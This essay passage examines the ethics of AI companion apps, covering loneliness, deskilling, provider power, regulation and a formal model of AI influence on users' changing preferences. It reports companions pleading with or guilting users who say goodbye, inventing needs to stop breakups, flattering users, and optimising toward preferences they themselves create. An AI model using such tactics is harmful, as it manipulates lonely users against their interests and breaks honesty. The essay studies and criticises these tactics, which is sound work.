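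**Being needed.** People benefit from loving others as well as from being loved, and Lott and Hasselberger think that companions leave out loving others. They quote the gerontologist Christina Victor, who doubts that AI would address loneliness, because relationships let older adults contribute as well as receive. The philosopher Shannon Vallor's *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011) argues that earlier debates about robots that look after people had neglected how caring for someone benefits the carer. Ruth could help her sister, who has a sick child, by babysitting for an evening, but nothing she does for her companion helps anyone in that way.

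Some users feel needed by their companions. Weijers and Munn describe people who regularly ask how their Replika is feeling and enjoy introducing it to new things, as a parent might. Providers could encourage this feeling by making companions seem needier, but the companions still wouldn't actually need their users, and the pretence is easy to abuse. Some companions have made up needs to stop young adults from breaking up with them.

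### Human friendships that are also unequal

Few human friendships provide all of these goods. Aristotle distinguished friendships based on usefulness, on pleasure, and on each friend's good character. Danaher's IEET essay treats the last kind as an ideal that requires shared values, honesty, equality and doing a variety of things together. He points out that most friendships fall well short of this ideal and are still worth having. A regular tennis partner might lie about his job and his family without spoiling the tennis. Danaher concludes that people can have valuable friendships of usefulness or pleasure with robots, even if the ideal is out of reach. In a later paper, *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), he argues that robots could plausibly meet the ideal.

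This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a relationship has no value unless it is a perfect friendship. It works less well against Lott and Hasselberger, who accept that care between people can be weak or conditional and still be real. The tennis partner probably doesn't want his opponent to break a leg, and not only because he would lose his Tuesday game. On their view, an AI companion has no such concern, so it differs from the tennis partner in kind, not just in degree. The example still shows that Ruth can reasonably enjoy something that involves very little care. She may need care from somebody, but not from everyone and everything she spends time with.

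### Practice at getting along with people

A companion that never gets tired or objects gives Ruth no practice with people who do. Vallor calls the general problem moral deskilling. *Rituals and Machines* (2019) sets out in detail her argument that virtues such as patience are like practical skills, which people acquire through repeated practice and suitable feedback. A technology that takes away the practice or the feedback can therefore leave people worse at treating others well, even if nobody intended it.

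One of her examples is the robot carer. A good nurse knows what a patient needs and how to provide it in a comforting way, and learns this from patients. If robots took over the work, people would have fewer chances to learn it and might come to think it was not worth learning. The same applies to disagreements. Ruth learns how to disagree with Dana partly by getting it wrong and seeing Dana's face. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* adds that people who get used to a companion that accepts being subordinate may find it harder to deal with equals, who expect respect and negotiation.

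The best experimental evidence for part of this argument concerns flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that endorsed their actions or with one that did not. After eight rounds of conversation, those with the flattering chatbot were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a second experiment, in which 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict described in writing, the difference was 28 per cent. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

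Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do after one conversation, so their results don't show that anyone lost a skill. The researchers also compared a flattering chatbot with a more critical one, not with having no chatbot. The experiments are evidence against a companion that always takes Ruth's side, but not against one that asks what her sister might be thinking.

A companion could even teach the skills that Vallor worries about. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 people to comfort a chatbot playing someone with a problem, such as losing a job. Everyone had three four-minute conversations, and some people received personal feedback from an AI coach after each one. Another language model scored them on skills such as encouraging the speaker to say more, acknowledging feelings, and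 avoiding unwanted advice. Of the people who had the coach, 21.6 per cent improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9 per cent of those who only practised and 9 per cent of those who watched two short videos.

What people learn from practising with a machine seems to depend largely on feedback. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) describes a randomised study of 94 novice counsellors who practised on simulated patients. Those who got no feedback became less empathetic. They learned to make fewer inappropriate suggestions, probably because the simulated patients reacted sceptically to suggestions, but the patients didn't respond differently to empathy. This agrees with Vallor's account, since the counsellors improved at the skill that affected their partner's reactions but lost empathy, which had no such effect.

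Ordinary evenings with a companion differ from this training. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment the human did the comforting, whereas Ruth usually receives comfort. The participants also knew they were practising, and the researchers didn't test whether they later treated anyone better. Some companion users do say they have learned from the relationship. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, one person reported becoming more patient when other people lash out, but a minority felt less comfortable with people than before, and one said it had become harder to open up to them.

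Whether Ruth loses skills therefore depends on what her companion does and on what it replaces. An hour with an agreeable chatbot reduces her practice with people if she would otherwise have called Dana, but not if she would have watched television. A coach could help her prepare for a difficult call to her sister, but she would still have to make the call.

### People with no one else to talk to

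Danaher's IEET essay considers two ways robots might cut people off from the best kind of friendship. One is that people might carry the shallow habits of a robot relationship over to their human friends. He thinks the opposite could happen, because treating robots as if they had feelings might train our empathy. But the case of the novice counsellors suggests that this would depend on how the robots responded.

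The other is that some people, especially in old age, might have only robots left to talk to. Danaher thinks it far-fetched that anyone would force this on them. He worries more that families will avoid elderly relatives because looking after them is unpleasant, and that shrinking younger generations won't be able to provide all the care. By taking over some of this care, robots could improve human relationships. A father who no longer needs his daughter's help to wash and dress might find it easier to talk to her as an equal.

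Symons and Sanwoolu concede that socially isolated people will probably be better off with AI companions if nothing can be done about their isolation. This is consistent with their argument, because an AI companion can be worth less than a friendship and still be much better than no company. Lott and Hasselberger are more doubtful. They accept that AI companions may help some people, but warn that treating loneliness with them may do harm, because it neglects the lonely person's ability to love and care for someone else.

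For a widower who cannot leave his flat, their warning is a reason to look for someone he could help, perhaps a student who wants to practise a language he speaks, but it isn't a good reason to take his AI companion away while he waits. Whether he has an alternative may also depend on other people's decisions. If his council offered him a companion and then cancelled his weekly visitor, the companion would have helped cause the isolation that seemed to justify it. Vallor accepts robot carers that take over exhausting tasks so that human carers have more time for the people they look after. A companion that replaced the visitor would instead take over the conversation and leave those tasks to people.

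## The case that the provider's power is the main problem

The provider of the widower's AI companion decides what it remembers, how it speaks, what it costs and whether it will exist next year. He cannot reverse these decisions, just as he cannot reverse the council's decision to cancel his visitor. Some critics therefore object to describing Ruth's trouble as a conflict among her own goals. If she wants to sleep but also wants to keep talking, and the company earns more when she keeps talking, the conflict is partly between her and the company.

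### The engagement-wellbeing paradox

Muldoon and Parke call this conflict the engagement-wellbeing paradox. People turn to companion apps to feel less lonely, but the companies earn money from continued use, so they can profit from prolonging that loneliness. The interests of company and user overlap up to a point, since few people will pay for a companion they don't value. They conflict when a deeper attachment earns the company more and leaves the user worse off.

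Muldoon and Parke call the result cruel companionship, adapting the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's term "cruel optimism", which means an attachment to something that seems to offer happiness but makes it harder to attain. Suppose Ruth opens the app because she is lonely. It affirms her so reliably that she comes to depend on it to calm down, which makes it hard to stop using. The company can change the companion or its price at any time, and she can only accept the change or leave. She spends evenings with the app, which requires nothing of her, instead of with people, so she gets lonelier and needs the app more. On this account, her loneliness also has public causes, such as cuts to mental health services and community life, and companies sell a private remedy for it.

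Some companies have behaved as this account predicts. Muldoon and Parke point to adverts in which Luka, the company behind Replika, appealed to lonely men and to people with childhood trauma. They also cite a study of Google Play reviews that found about 800 reports of Replika companions introducing unwanted sexual content and carrying on when users told them to stop.

The sums per user are small. They cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use through subscriptions and could earn five times as much with advertising. If Ruth talked for two hours every evening, the app would earn $1.80 from her in a 30-day month, or $9 with advertising.

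*The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) argues that the law should forbid undisclosed promotion in companion conversations, even where each user's loss looks trivial. A user can recognise an advert next to a news article. But if her companion mentions a brand of sleeping tablet after she has slept badly, she will probably take it as advice from something that knows her.

The paradox is an argument about incentives, and Muldoon and Parke accept that it doesn't describe every user. They also leave out general assistants such as ChatGPT, whose makers have different financial incentives. Most people who use AI socially use one of these assistants. A company can also have an incentive without acting on it. Better evidence would come from what happens when a user wants to leave and the company wants them to stay.

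### What companions do when users say goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot, especially after a long conversation. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and two colleagues tested how six popular apps respond. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times per app, and two people judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving.

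| App | Share of goodbyes that met with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five averaged 37.4 per cent. The companions most often suggested that the user was leaving too soon. They also claimed to be hurt, hinted at something the user would miss, or described holding the user back.

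These replies came after only four exchanges, so they did not grow out of a long relationship. But the test cannot show that the companies planned them. Character.ai offers millions of user-created characters, including one called "possessive boyfriend", and a character like that will naturally object when a user says goodbye. A company that only tolerated such replies would still benefit if they worked.

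An experiment with 1,161 adults suggests that a companion's reply to a goodbye can keep users talking longer. Participants talked with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. When the companion replied with a plain goodbye, they stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When it said it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it pleaded ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), they stayed for 42 seconds.

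When the companion hinted at something more, curiosity explained why people stayed, and anger helped to explain the extra messages in every group. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In three quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 per cent the person replied politely, as though they didn't want to seem rude to the software.

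Eighty extra seconds is a small effect, and participants said goodbye when the researchers told them to, not because they wanted to go to bed. A companion Ruth had confided in for a year might keep her talking longer, or she might have learned to ignore it. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, but both are far shorter than a year. The tactic is still a clear example of social reward hacking.

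### Relationships with no natural end

Pleading makes a single conversation hard to end, and the lack of a natural endpoint can make a whole relationship hard to end. Friends quarrel, move away or die, but a companion can continue for as long as someone maintains it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, by Knox and colleagues, lists this as a harmful trait because the user has to end the relationship alone and may feel guilty about it. The paper quotes a Replika user who worried about what would become of the companion once they were no longer there to talk. Possible causes of the missing endpoints include the commercial incentive to keep users forever and product cycles too short to test what happens after years of use.

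Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if people are worse off than they would be without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. They therefore only have to show that a better design was available, not that endless companionship is worse than losing a friend. One of their examples is the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet popular with children in the 1990s. Neglected pets died, which upset their owners, but some well-raised pets found a partner and moved out. An AI companion could similarly become more independent over time or bring its story to a close. Many users would hate this, and a provider that imposed an ending would be using the power that other critics complain about.

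A relationship with a companion can also end because the company stops supporting the product. After Sony stopped repairing its AIBO robot dogs, owners in Japan held mourning ceremonies. Knox and colleagues suggest insurance to keep the servers running, or contracts that oblige a company to release its code. They present their links between traits and harms as hypotheses for others to test.

### Rewriting the relationship from outside

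Lange explains why a provider's power over a companion might be wrong even if the provider never misuses it. Friends expect each other to be committed, to be safe to confide in, and to answer for treating each other badly. These expectations make sense, Lange argues, only in a relationship that meets three conditions:

- Independence: what each party contributes comes from that party, and not from an outsider's specifications.
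- Non-control: no outsider can decide or change at will how either party behaves in the relationship.
- Non-substitutability: no outsider can replace or remake one party while the relationship formally continues.

Ruth's friendship with Dana meets all of them. Dana's upbringing influenced how she treats people, but her kindness and impatience are now her own. Her boss can make her work late but can't make her indifferent to Ruth. If Dana moved abroad, nobody could send a replacement to carry on the friendship.

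The companion meets none of them. Its provider sets its tone, limits and memory, and its replies vary only within those settings. The provider can change the settings at any time, or replace the underlying model with another that inherits Ruth's conversation history and keeps the companion's name. Lange calls this unilateral relationship revision power. The provider can change how the companion treats Ruth, and she cannot hold the provider to account within the conversation. If the companion turned cold, Ruth could ask it why, as she could ask Dana, but the companion would not have made the decision.

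Some human relationships are also subject to a third party's control. Parents, for example, hire their child's nanny, set her hours and can dismiss her. Lange replies that the parents control only the nanny's job. If they dislike her temperament, they have to find someone else, whereas a provider can change an AI companion's temperament.

Lange objects to combining such power with a product that encourages people to expect commitment. The power alone is not wrong, since novelists have it over their characters. If a financial firm gives its advisers scripts for winning clients' trust, and the clients come to rely on the advisers, the firm cannot then say that it never promised anything, because it set out to create that reliance. A disclaimer in the contract doesn't cancel the firm's obligation, and on this view a companion app's terms of service don't cancel the provider's. Nor does Ruth's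 knowledge that she is talking to software, since the provider built in the memory and the warmth so that she would rely on the companion anyway. Lange concludes that there is a weighty moral reason against such designs, though other reasons can outweigh it.

Three problems follow. When the companion tells Ruth that it will always be there for her, nobody in the conversation has made that commitment. When she confides in it about her nephew, someone she cannot talk to decides what happens to the information. If an update spoils the relationship, nobody in the conversation can apologise for it. The company could apologise publicly or reverse the update, but Lange sees a reversal as another use of the same power.

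This argument relies heavily on accountability inside the conversation, but Ruth can also complain to the company, sue it or join a protest, as a bank's customers can. Lange answers that relying on a companion is different from relying on a tool. Users are disappointed when an office program fails, but a companion has led them to expect loyalty. That reply is strongest for apps that advertise a companion who cares. Lange accepts that the objection is weaker for a general assistant, but argues that a provider that foresees and permits companion-like use takes on some of the same obligations.

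### Changes at Replika and ChatGPT

In February 2023 Luka removed sexually explicit role-play from Replika. Lange recounts that users described companions they had known for months as "cold" or "a different person". According to Muldoon and Parke, some were so distressed that moderators of Replika forums on Reddit felt they had to post suicide prevention information. Yet the hundreds of complaints about unwanted advances suggest that other users wanted less sexual content and may have been relieved by the update.

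In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, so flattering that it endorsed harmful ideas, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. In August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's main interface. Many users protested, and Knox and colleagues note that some seemed to be mourning the model. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews, singles out model updates as an outside influence that can derail users' relationships with the chatbot.

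The protests show that users have some power, at least when there are enough of them. The April reversal also shows why providers should keep some power to change a companion, since OpenAI used it to remove a dangerous fault. Lange therefore proposes limits on how providers use this power. They should not design companions to make commitments that the company won't honor. Independent reviewers should examine updates that affect established relationships. Users should get notice of personality changes, time to opt out, and a copy of their history.

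Letting users opt out of an update would be risky when the update fixes a safety problem, because the people most attached to a flattering model may also be the people it harms most. A provider could reasonably refuse an opt-out in that case and still give users notice and an explanation.

### The sale of Character.AI

When a companion company fails, it can sell its users' conversations. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell or license all or most of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Earlier that year it had settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that state attorneys general say the company's data include chats from more than 21 million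 American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

The government and the company disagreed about who could decide what happened to those chats. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that 39 states, Washington, D.C. and the federal official who oversees bankruptcies asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman. The company argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer. The judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. The states had set nine conditions for handling user data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the standard contract for bidders included none of them.

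The first bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, incorporated on 13 November. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the bidder's agreement, users' chats would move without their further consent and promises about their privacy would end when the sale closed. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, secret until the judge made disclosure a condition of going ahead. By then 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale.

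On 2 December, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won its bankruptcy auction with a bid of more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was in cash. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for certain assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Character.AI says the accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the sales still need approval from a Delaware court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

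For an adult who told one of the characters about an eating disorder two years ago, the sale keeps the character running but gives that disclosure to a company that did not exist when the user made it. Closing the service and deleting everything would keep the disclosure private but end the relationship. Users could reasonably want either, so it would be fairer for the seller to ask each of them before transferring anything.

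### How laws divide the decision

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it leaves most decisions to adult users and providers. An operator must disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human, and must have a published procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. For these users, it must also take steps to keep the companion from producing sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law requires regular reminders for adults as well.

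An earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage heavier use. Legislators removed this clause, so the enacted law has no general rule against encouraging dependence. It also sets no duties to users when a provider changes or closes a companion.

China's internet regulator proposed much more intervention in draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025. The draft would bar providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce addiction and dependence. Providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave emotional companionship services easily and without obstruction. They would also have to assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene in serious cases.

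The rule against obstructing users is the easiest of these to enforce. An inspector could repeat the test of 200 goodbyes without waiting to see whether users were harmed. The rule about design goals is harder to apply, because a company can make many people dependent without ever writing that down as an aim. But it sensibly allows a companion to be a widower's only company, unless the provider set out to replace his other contacts.

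But assessing dependence would require providers to analyse intimate conversations. The draft also called for training data consistent with "core socialist values". Rules like these reduce the company's power over Ruth's companion, but give some of that power to the state instead of to Ruth.

### Whether a better provider would be enough

One reply to these critics is that companies that mistreat their users will lose them to better ones. The farewell study partly supports this. In its last experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange with a companion and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after pleading and 74 after the companion grabbed the user by the arm. But it was only 43 after the companion said it had one more thing to say, the tactic that had kept people longest. Competition may therefore drive out crude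 manipulation while rewarding the subtler kind. The participants were also only predicting what they would do with an imaginary app. Ruth would lose a year of shared history by leaving a real one unless she could take it with her, so a right to move that history would make competition work better.

How a provider charges also matters. If Ruth pays a flat monthly fee, she pays the same for ten minutes a night as for three hours, while every extra reply adds to the provider's computing bill. The provider wants her to renew but needn't care how long she talks. This weakens the engagement-wellbeing paradox without removing it, since she may renew because she feels unable to leave. Replika sells subscriptions, yet its companions pressured users in almost a third of the test goodbyes. Flourish never did so in the tests. It is a public benefit corporation, meaning its legal purpose includes a public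 good as well as profit, and it sold no premium extras at the time. One app can't show that legal form made the difference, but it does show that a companion can let users leave without pressure.

Suppose a charity ran Ruth's companion without adverts, and the companion never pleaded with her. Lange thinks the charity would still do something wrong if it encouraged expectations it couldn't meet, although it could justify this more easily than a company that profited from them. Without profit, the charity would have one less strong reason to handle Ruth's three conflicts badly, but it would still face all of them, including whether the companion should soothe her or challenge her about her sister.

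Ruth could even run the companion on her own computer. Lange agrees that no outsider could then rewrite it, but on an angry night Ruth herself could delete the instruction that makes it ask about her sister.

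## Which preferences count when the companion changes them

If Ruth deletes that instruction, she overrules her January self, who wanted to get on better with her sister. If the companion drops the subject in December, it fails her earlier self, who can no longer object, but if it keeps raising the subject, it annoys her present self. Friends usually accept it when someone changes their mind. But if the companion helped change Ruth's mind, obeying her means acting on a preference it helped create.

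### A model of changing preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem mathematically. It begins with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse if she ever requests unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. An assistant that has learned to maximise her future satisfaction might not only comply but also soothe her worries about her health, because that leaves her more satisfied than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice ends up content, though her earlier self might be horrified.

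Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard way to describe a task in reinforcement learning. In the standard version, an AI system observes the state of the world and takes an action, which leads to a new state and earns a reward determined by a single fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. Ruth can therefore score the same reply differently in January and in December.

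A policy is a rule for what the AI does in each situation. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function that the person could come to have. If Ruth's possible selves don't all rank the same policy first, someone has to decide whose judgement counts. More data about Ruth would not remove the ambiguity, because it remains even when Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows every reward function and how each action would change the person.

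The model also needs a definition of influence. Carroll and colleagues define it relative to an inaction baseline, which is how the person's reward function would have developed if the AI had done nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes that development or the probabilities of different developments. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person. This definition of influence doesn't require intent, so it covers a companion that changes Ruth as a side effect of pleasing her.

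Inaction is hard to define for a companion because it could mean silence, a polite but neutral reply, or no companion at all. Without a companion, Ruth might have called Dana, or she might have sat alone and grown angrier. Carroll and colleagues admit that this baseline is difficult to identify in practice, and they recommend more caution about influence where identifying it is especially difficult.

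### Five evenings with a companion

Leo, another invented user, has plenty of friends and has just installed a companion app. Each evening the companion does one of two things. It can deepen his attachment by saying how much it missed him and asking him to stay, or it can hold back, which means chatting pleasantly and letting him get on with his evening. Leo's opinion of this depends on whether he is outgoing or attached:

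| Leo's state | Deepen attachment | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | −3 | +1 |
| Attached | +4 | 0 |

Leo starts out outgoing. If the companion spends an evening deepening the relationship, he is attached by the next evening, but an evening of holding back makes him outgoing again. Holding back is the inaction baseline.

If the companion deepens his attachment on all five evenings, he dislikes the first and enjoys the other four:

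−3 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13.

If the companion always holds back, the user stays outgoing and scores each of the five evenings at 1, for a total of 5. Deepening is much better when judged by how he feels at the time.

Outgoing Leo would disagree. If someone described all five evenings to him in advance, he would score deepening at −3 an evening, or −15 in total, and holding back at 5 in total. He knows that he would come to enjoy the attachment, but he doesn't want to become a person who enjoys it. Attached Leo, looking back on the five evenings of deepening, would give them a total of 20. Leo therefore ends up approving of whichever policy the companion follows, because holding back leaves him outgoing and deepening makes him attached.

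Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious test for such disagreements. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every possible self scores it at least as high as inaction. Deepening fails because outgoing Leo scores it 20 points lower than holding back, and he would score even one evening of it 4 points lower. Only holding back passes, and it does so automatically because it is the baseline. Attached Leo would still much prefer deepening, which he scores at 20, compared with 0 for holding back.

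The companion's choice also depends on how many evenings ahead it plans. If it planned only two evenings ahead, it would hold back, because deepening would earn −3 + 4 = 1 and holding back would earn 2. Over three evenings, deepening earns 5 and holding back earns 3, and the difference grows by 3 points with every further evening.

This complicates the proposal by Anderson and colleagues that providers judge companions by results over weeks or months. A longer view sometimes helps, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of clickbait, which wins clicks today but makes people distrust a site's recommendations, so only a short-sighted system would choose it. But more time also allows slower kinds of influence, including influence that lowers satisfaction at first and raises it later. Carroll and colleagues prove this for simple cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If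 the changed person would be more satisfied on average, a system that maximizes total satisfaction over a long enough period will change them.

### Eight ways to choose whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI system. The objectives differ in whose scores count, and Leo's five evenings illustrate the results of each one.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Best policy for Leo | Main flaw |
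|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Deepen | Favours turning people into selves who are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to the whole period | Deepen | Gives earlier selves no say, so any influence that wins approval later counts as a success |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, applied to the whole period | Hold back | Can lock people into old wishes or make their later selves miserable |
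| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each moment without the AI | Hold back | Gives up on improving people's preferences beyond their natural course, and can still lead to harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave the natural course of their preferences unchanged | Hold back | Often leaves the AI with little to do |
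| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next action only | Hold back, but deepen if he is already attached | Ignores later effects, makes the AI less capable, and can still lead to influence |
| Privileged reward | Those of one self that the designer considers correct | Depends on which Leo the designer picks | Requires a moral choice, and can still push the person away from the chosen self |
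| ParetoUD | Those of every self the person could become, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Hold back | Often permits nothing except inaction |

The last objective combines unambiguous desirability (UD) with Pareto efficiency. Among the policies that pass the cautious UD test, it selects one where any change that benefits one self would harm another.

Several of these objectives resemble existing practice. A recommender system that maximises total clicks uses something like real-time reward, since each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Training chatbots on ratings resembles final reward, because people judge a reply after it has affected them, so a reply can score well by flattering them or hiding information. It also resembles myopic reward, because it usually optimises only the next reply. Asking users months later whether they are glad, as Anderson and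 colleagues suggest, would catch some delayed harm but would still rely on the final self's preferences, so if the companion has made Leo love its company, he will say in March that he is glad.

Under initial reward, a companion gains nothing by changing a user's preferences, because only the first ones count. But if the provider first measured Leo's preferences when he was already attached, the companion would keep deepening the attachment even if he later wanted to go out again. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a man who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might go on encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

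Initial reward can also make someone miserable for the sake of an ambition. In a case Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but does nothing about it. An assistant that serves his initial wishes persuades him to start. Once he is a poet he hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it judges his life only by the preferences he had at the start. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, since without the assistant he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

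The cautious objectives would leave Derek alone, but they would also rule out much help. People go to tutors and therapists partly to be changed, and some of their possible selves may object. The baseline, meaning what would happen without the companion, can also be poor. A lonely widower might gradually stop wanting company, and an AI system that had to preserve this course could not try to revive his interest. Carroll and colleagues say that if only inaction passes the cautious test, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

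Another problem with adding up scores from different selves is that it assumes a point means the same to each of them. If outgoing Leo knew how the scores were added up, he could report his dislike of deepening as −30 instead of −3, and holding back would win. Attached Leo could then exaggerate in the other direction. Carroll and colleagues see no obvious point at which the exaggeration would stop.

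### The same numbers with a different story

Mina, a third invented user, is shy. Each evening her companion can urge her to join a local club or leave her alone. When she is shy, she scores urging at −3 and being left alone at +1. When she is sociable, she scores urging at +4 and being left alone at 0. Urging makes her sociable by the next evening, and being left alone for an evening makes her shy again.

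Mina's case has the same numbers as Leo's and differs only in the labels, but many people who think Leo's companion should hold back would want Mina's to urge her to go to the club, at least a little. A rule based only on the scores and the effects of each action can't give both answers. Using real-time reward gets Mina to the club but also makes Leo dependent, while using the cautious test protects Leo but leaves Mina at home.

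Carroll and colleagues make the same argument with two examples. In one, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see any, but if he saw them he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. In the other, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once it had energised her she would want more of them. The two cases are mathematically identical, so Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if there is a right answer in each, the structure of the model may not be enough to find it.

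One could object that the model leaves out what distinguishes the cases, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate them, but doubt that developers could ever collect everything relevant, because people's ratings mix their considered preferences with tiredness, bias and mistaken beliefs. One could also reject the intuition about Mina, since she has said no and urging her anyway may be paternalistic. But that objection relies on her right to refuse, which the model's numbers also leave out.

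### Earlier and later selves

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) writes that between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted most of all to be a poet, and wanted to become one even if he later lost the desire. He did eventually lose it, though he never decided that poetry was less worthwhile. He asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now, and expects most people to find that hard to believe. If they are right, the fact that Ruth once badly wanted to call her sister gives her no reason to do so in December.

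Desires that depend on a judgement of value are different. Parfit takes an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a young man who values spontaneity and risk predicts that in twenty years he will value security and status. Parfit argues that if the young man thinks those later values are worthless, it would be irrational for him to give them the same weight as his current ones. Similarly, if outgoing Leo thinks an attached life is a poor one, he need not be swayed by the fact that his attached self would score deepening at 20.

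According to Parfit, a person who can predict what their wiser later self will think, and believes that opinion is wiser, has in effect already adopted it, so expecting to grow wiser gives them no further reason to defer to that later self. He also allows that a change of values can be a corruption, in which case the earlier values deserve more weight. But on his account, people who accept that their values have become corrupt still believe in their old values, even if they care less about them. So if the companion has corrupted Ruth's values and she wholeheartedly accepts the new ones, she won't see the change as corruption.

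Parfit is discussing how a person should choose, and a person always chooses at a particular time, so Leo can give priority to what he values now. This approach gives less guidance to a companion that will serve him for years, because its policy applies to many evenings and he may have different values on each.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a compromise between these selves. A person judges each option by a weighted average of the scores their past, present and future selves would give it if the person chose it. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. Suppose her present and future selves would both score the conservation job at 6. Her present self scores police work at 2, but if she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more and would score it at 18. Under this proposal, she should join only if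 her future self gets more than a quarter of the weight.

For Leo the threshold is higher. His outgoing self scores five evenings of deepening at −15, and the attached self that would result scores them at 20. If the companion holds back, he stays outgoing and scores the evenings at 5. With *w* as the weight of the attached self, deepening is better when

20 × *w* − 15 × (1 − *w*) > 5,

which means that *w* must be greater than four sevenths. Pettigrew suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present values, so outgoing Leo would probably choose against attachment. Nor could the companion change the result simply by making the attachment more intense. A self who scored deepening at 400 would have values even further from outgoing Leo's, so its weight would fall.

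Someone still has to choose the weights. In a post on the blog *Open for Debate*, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew compares a person to a collective whose present self makes decisions for all the others. The present self owes something to future selves, who will live with the results, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices. Pettigrew accepts that these obligations don't determine exact weights. Carroll and colleagues add that plans can become inconsistent if a person sets new weights at each decision. After one evening of deepening, Leo is attached when he sets the weights. Unless he gives considerable weight to his old self, the method will now favor continuing, even though it originally favored not starting.

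A promise can give an earlier self more power. Pettigrew retells Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit land and signs a document that gives it to the peasants. He makes his wife promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel the document. Years later, he has become conservative and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because the older man is different enough from the younger one that he can't release her from the promise. Alice's instruction about unhealthy food has the same form.

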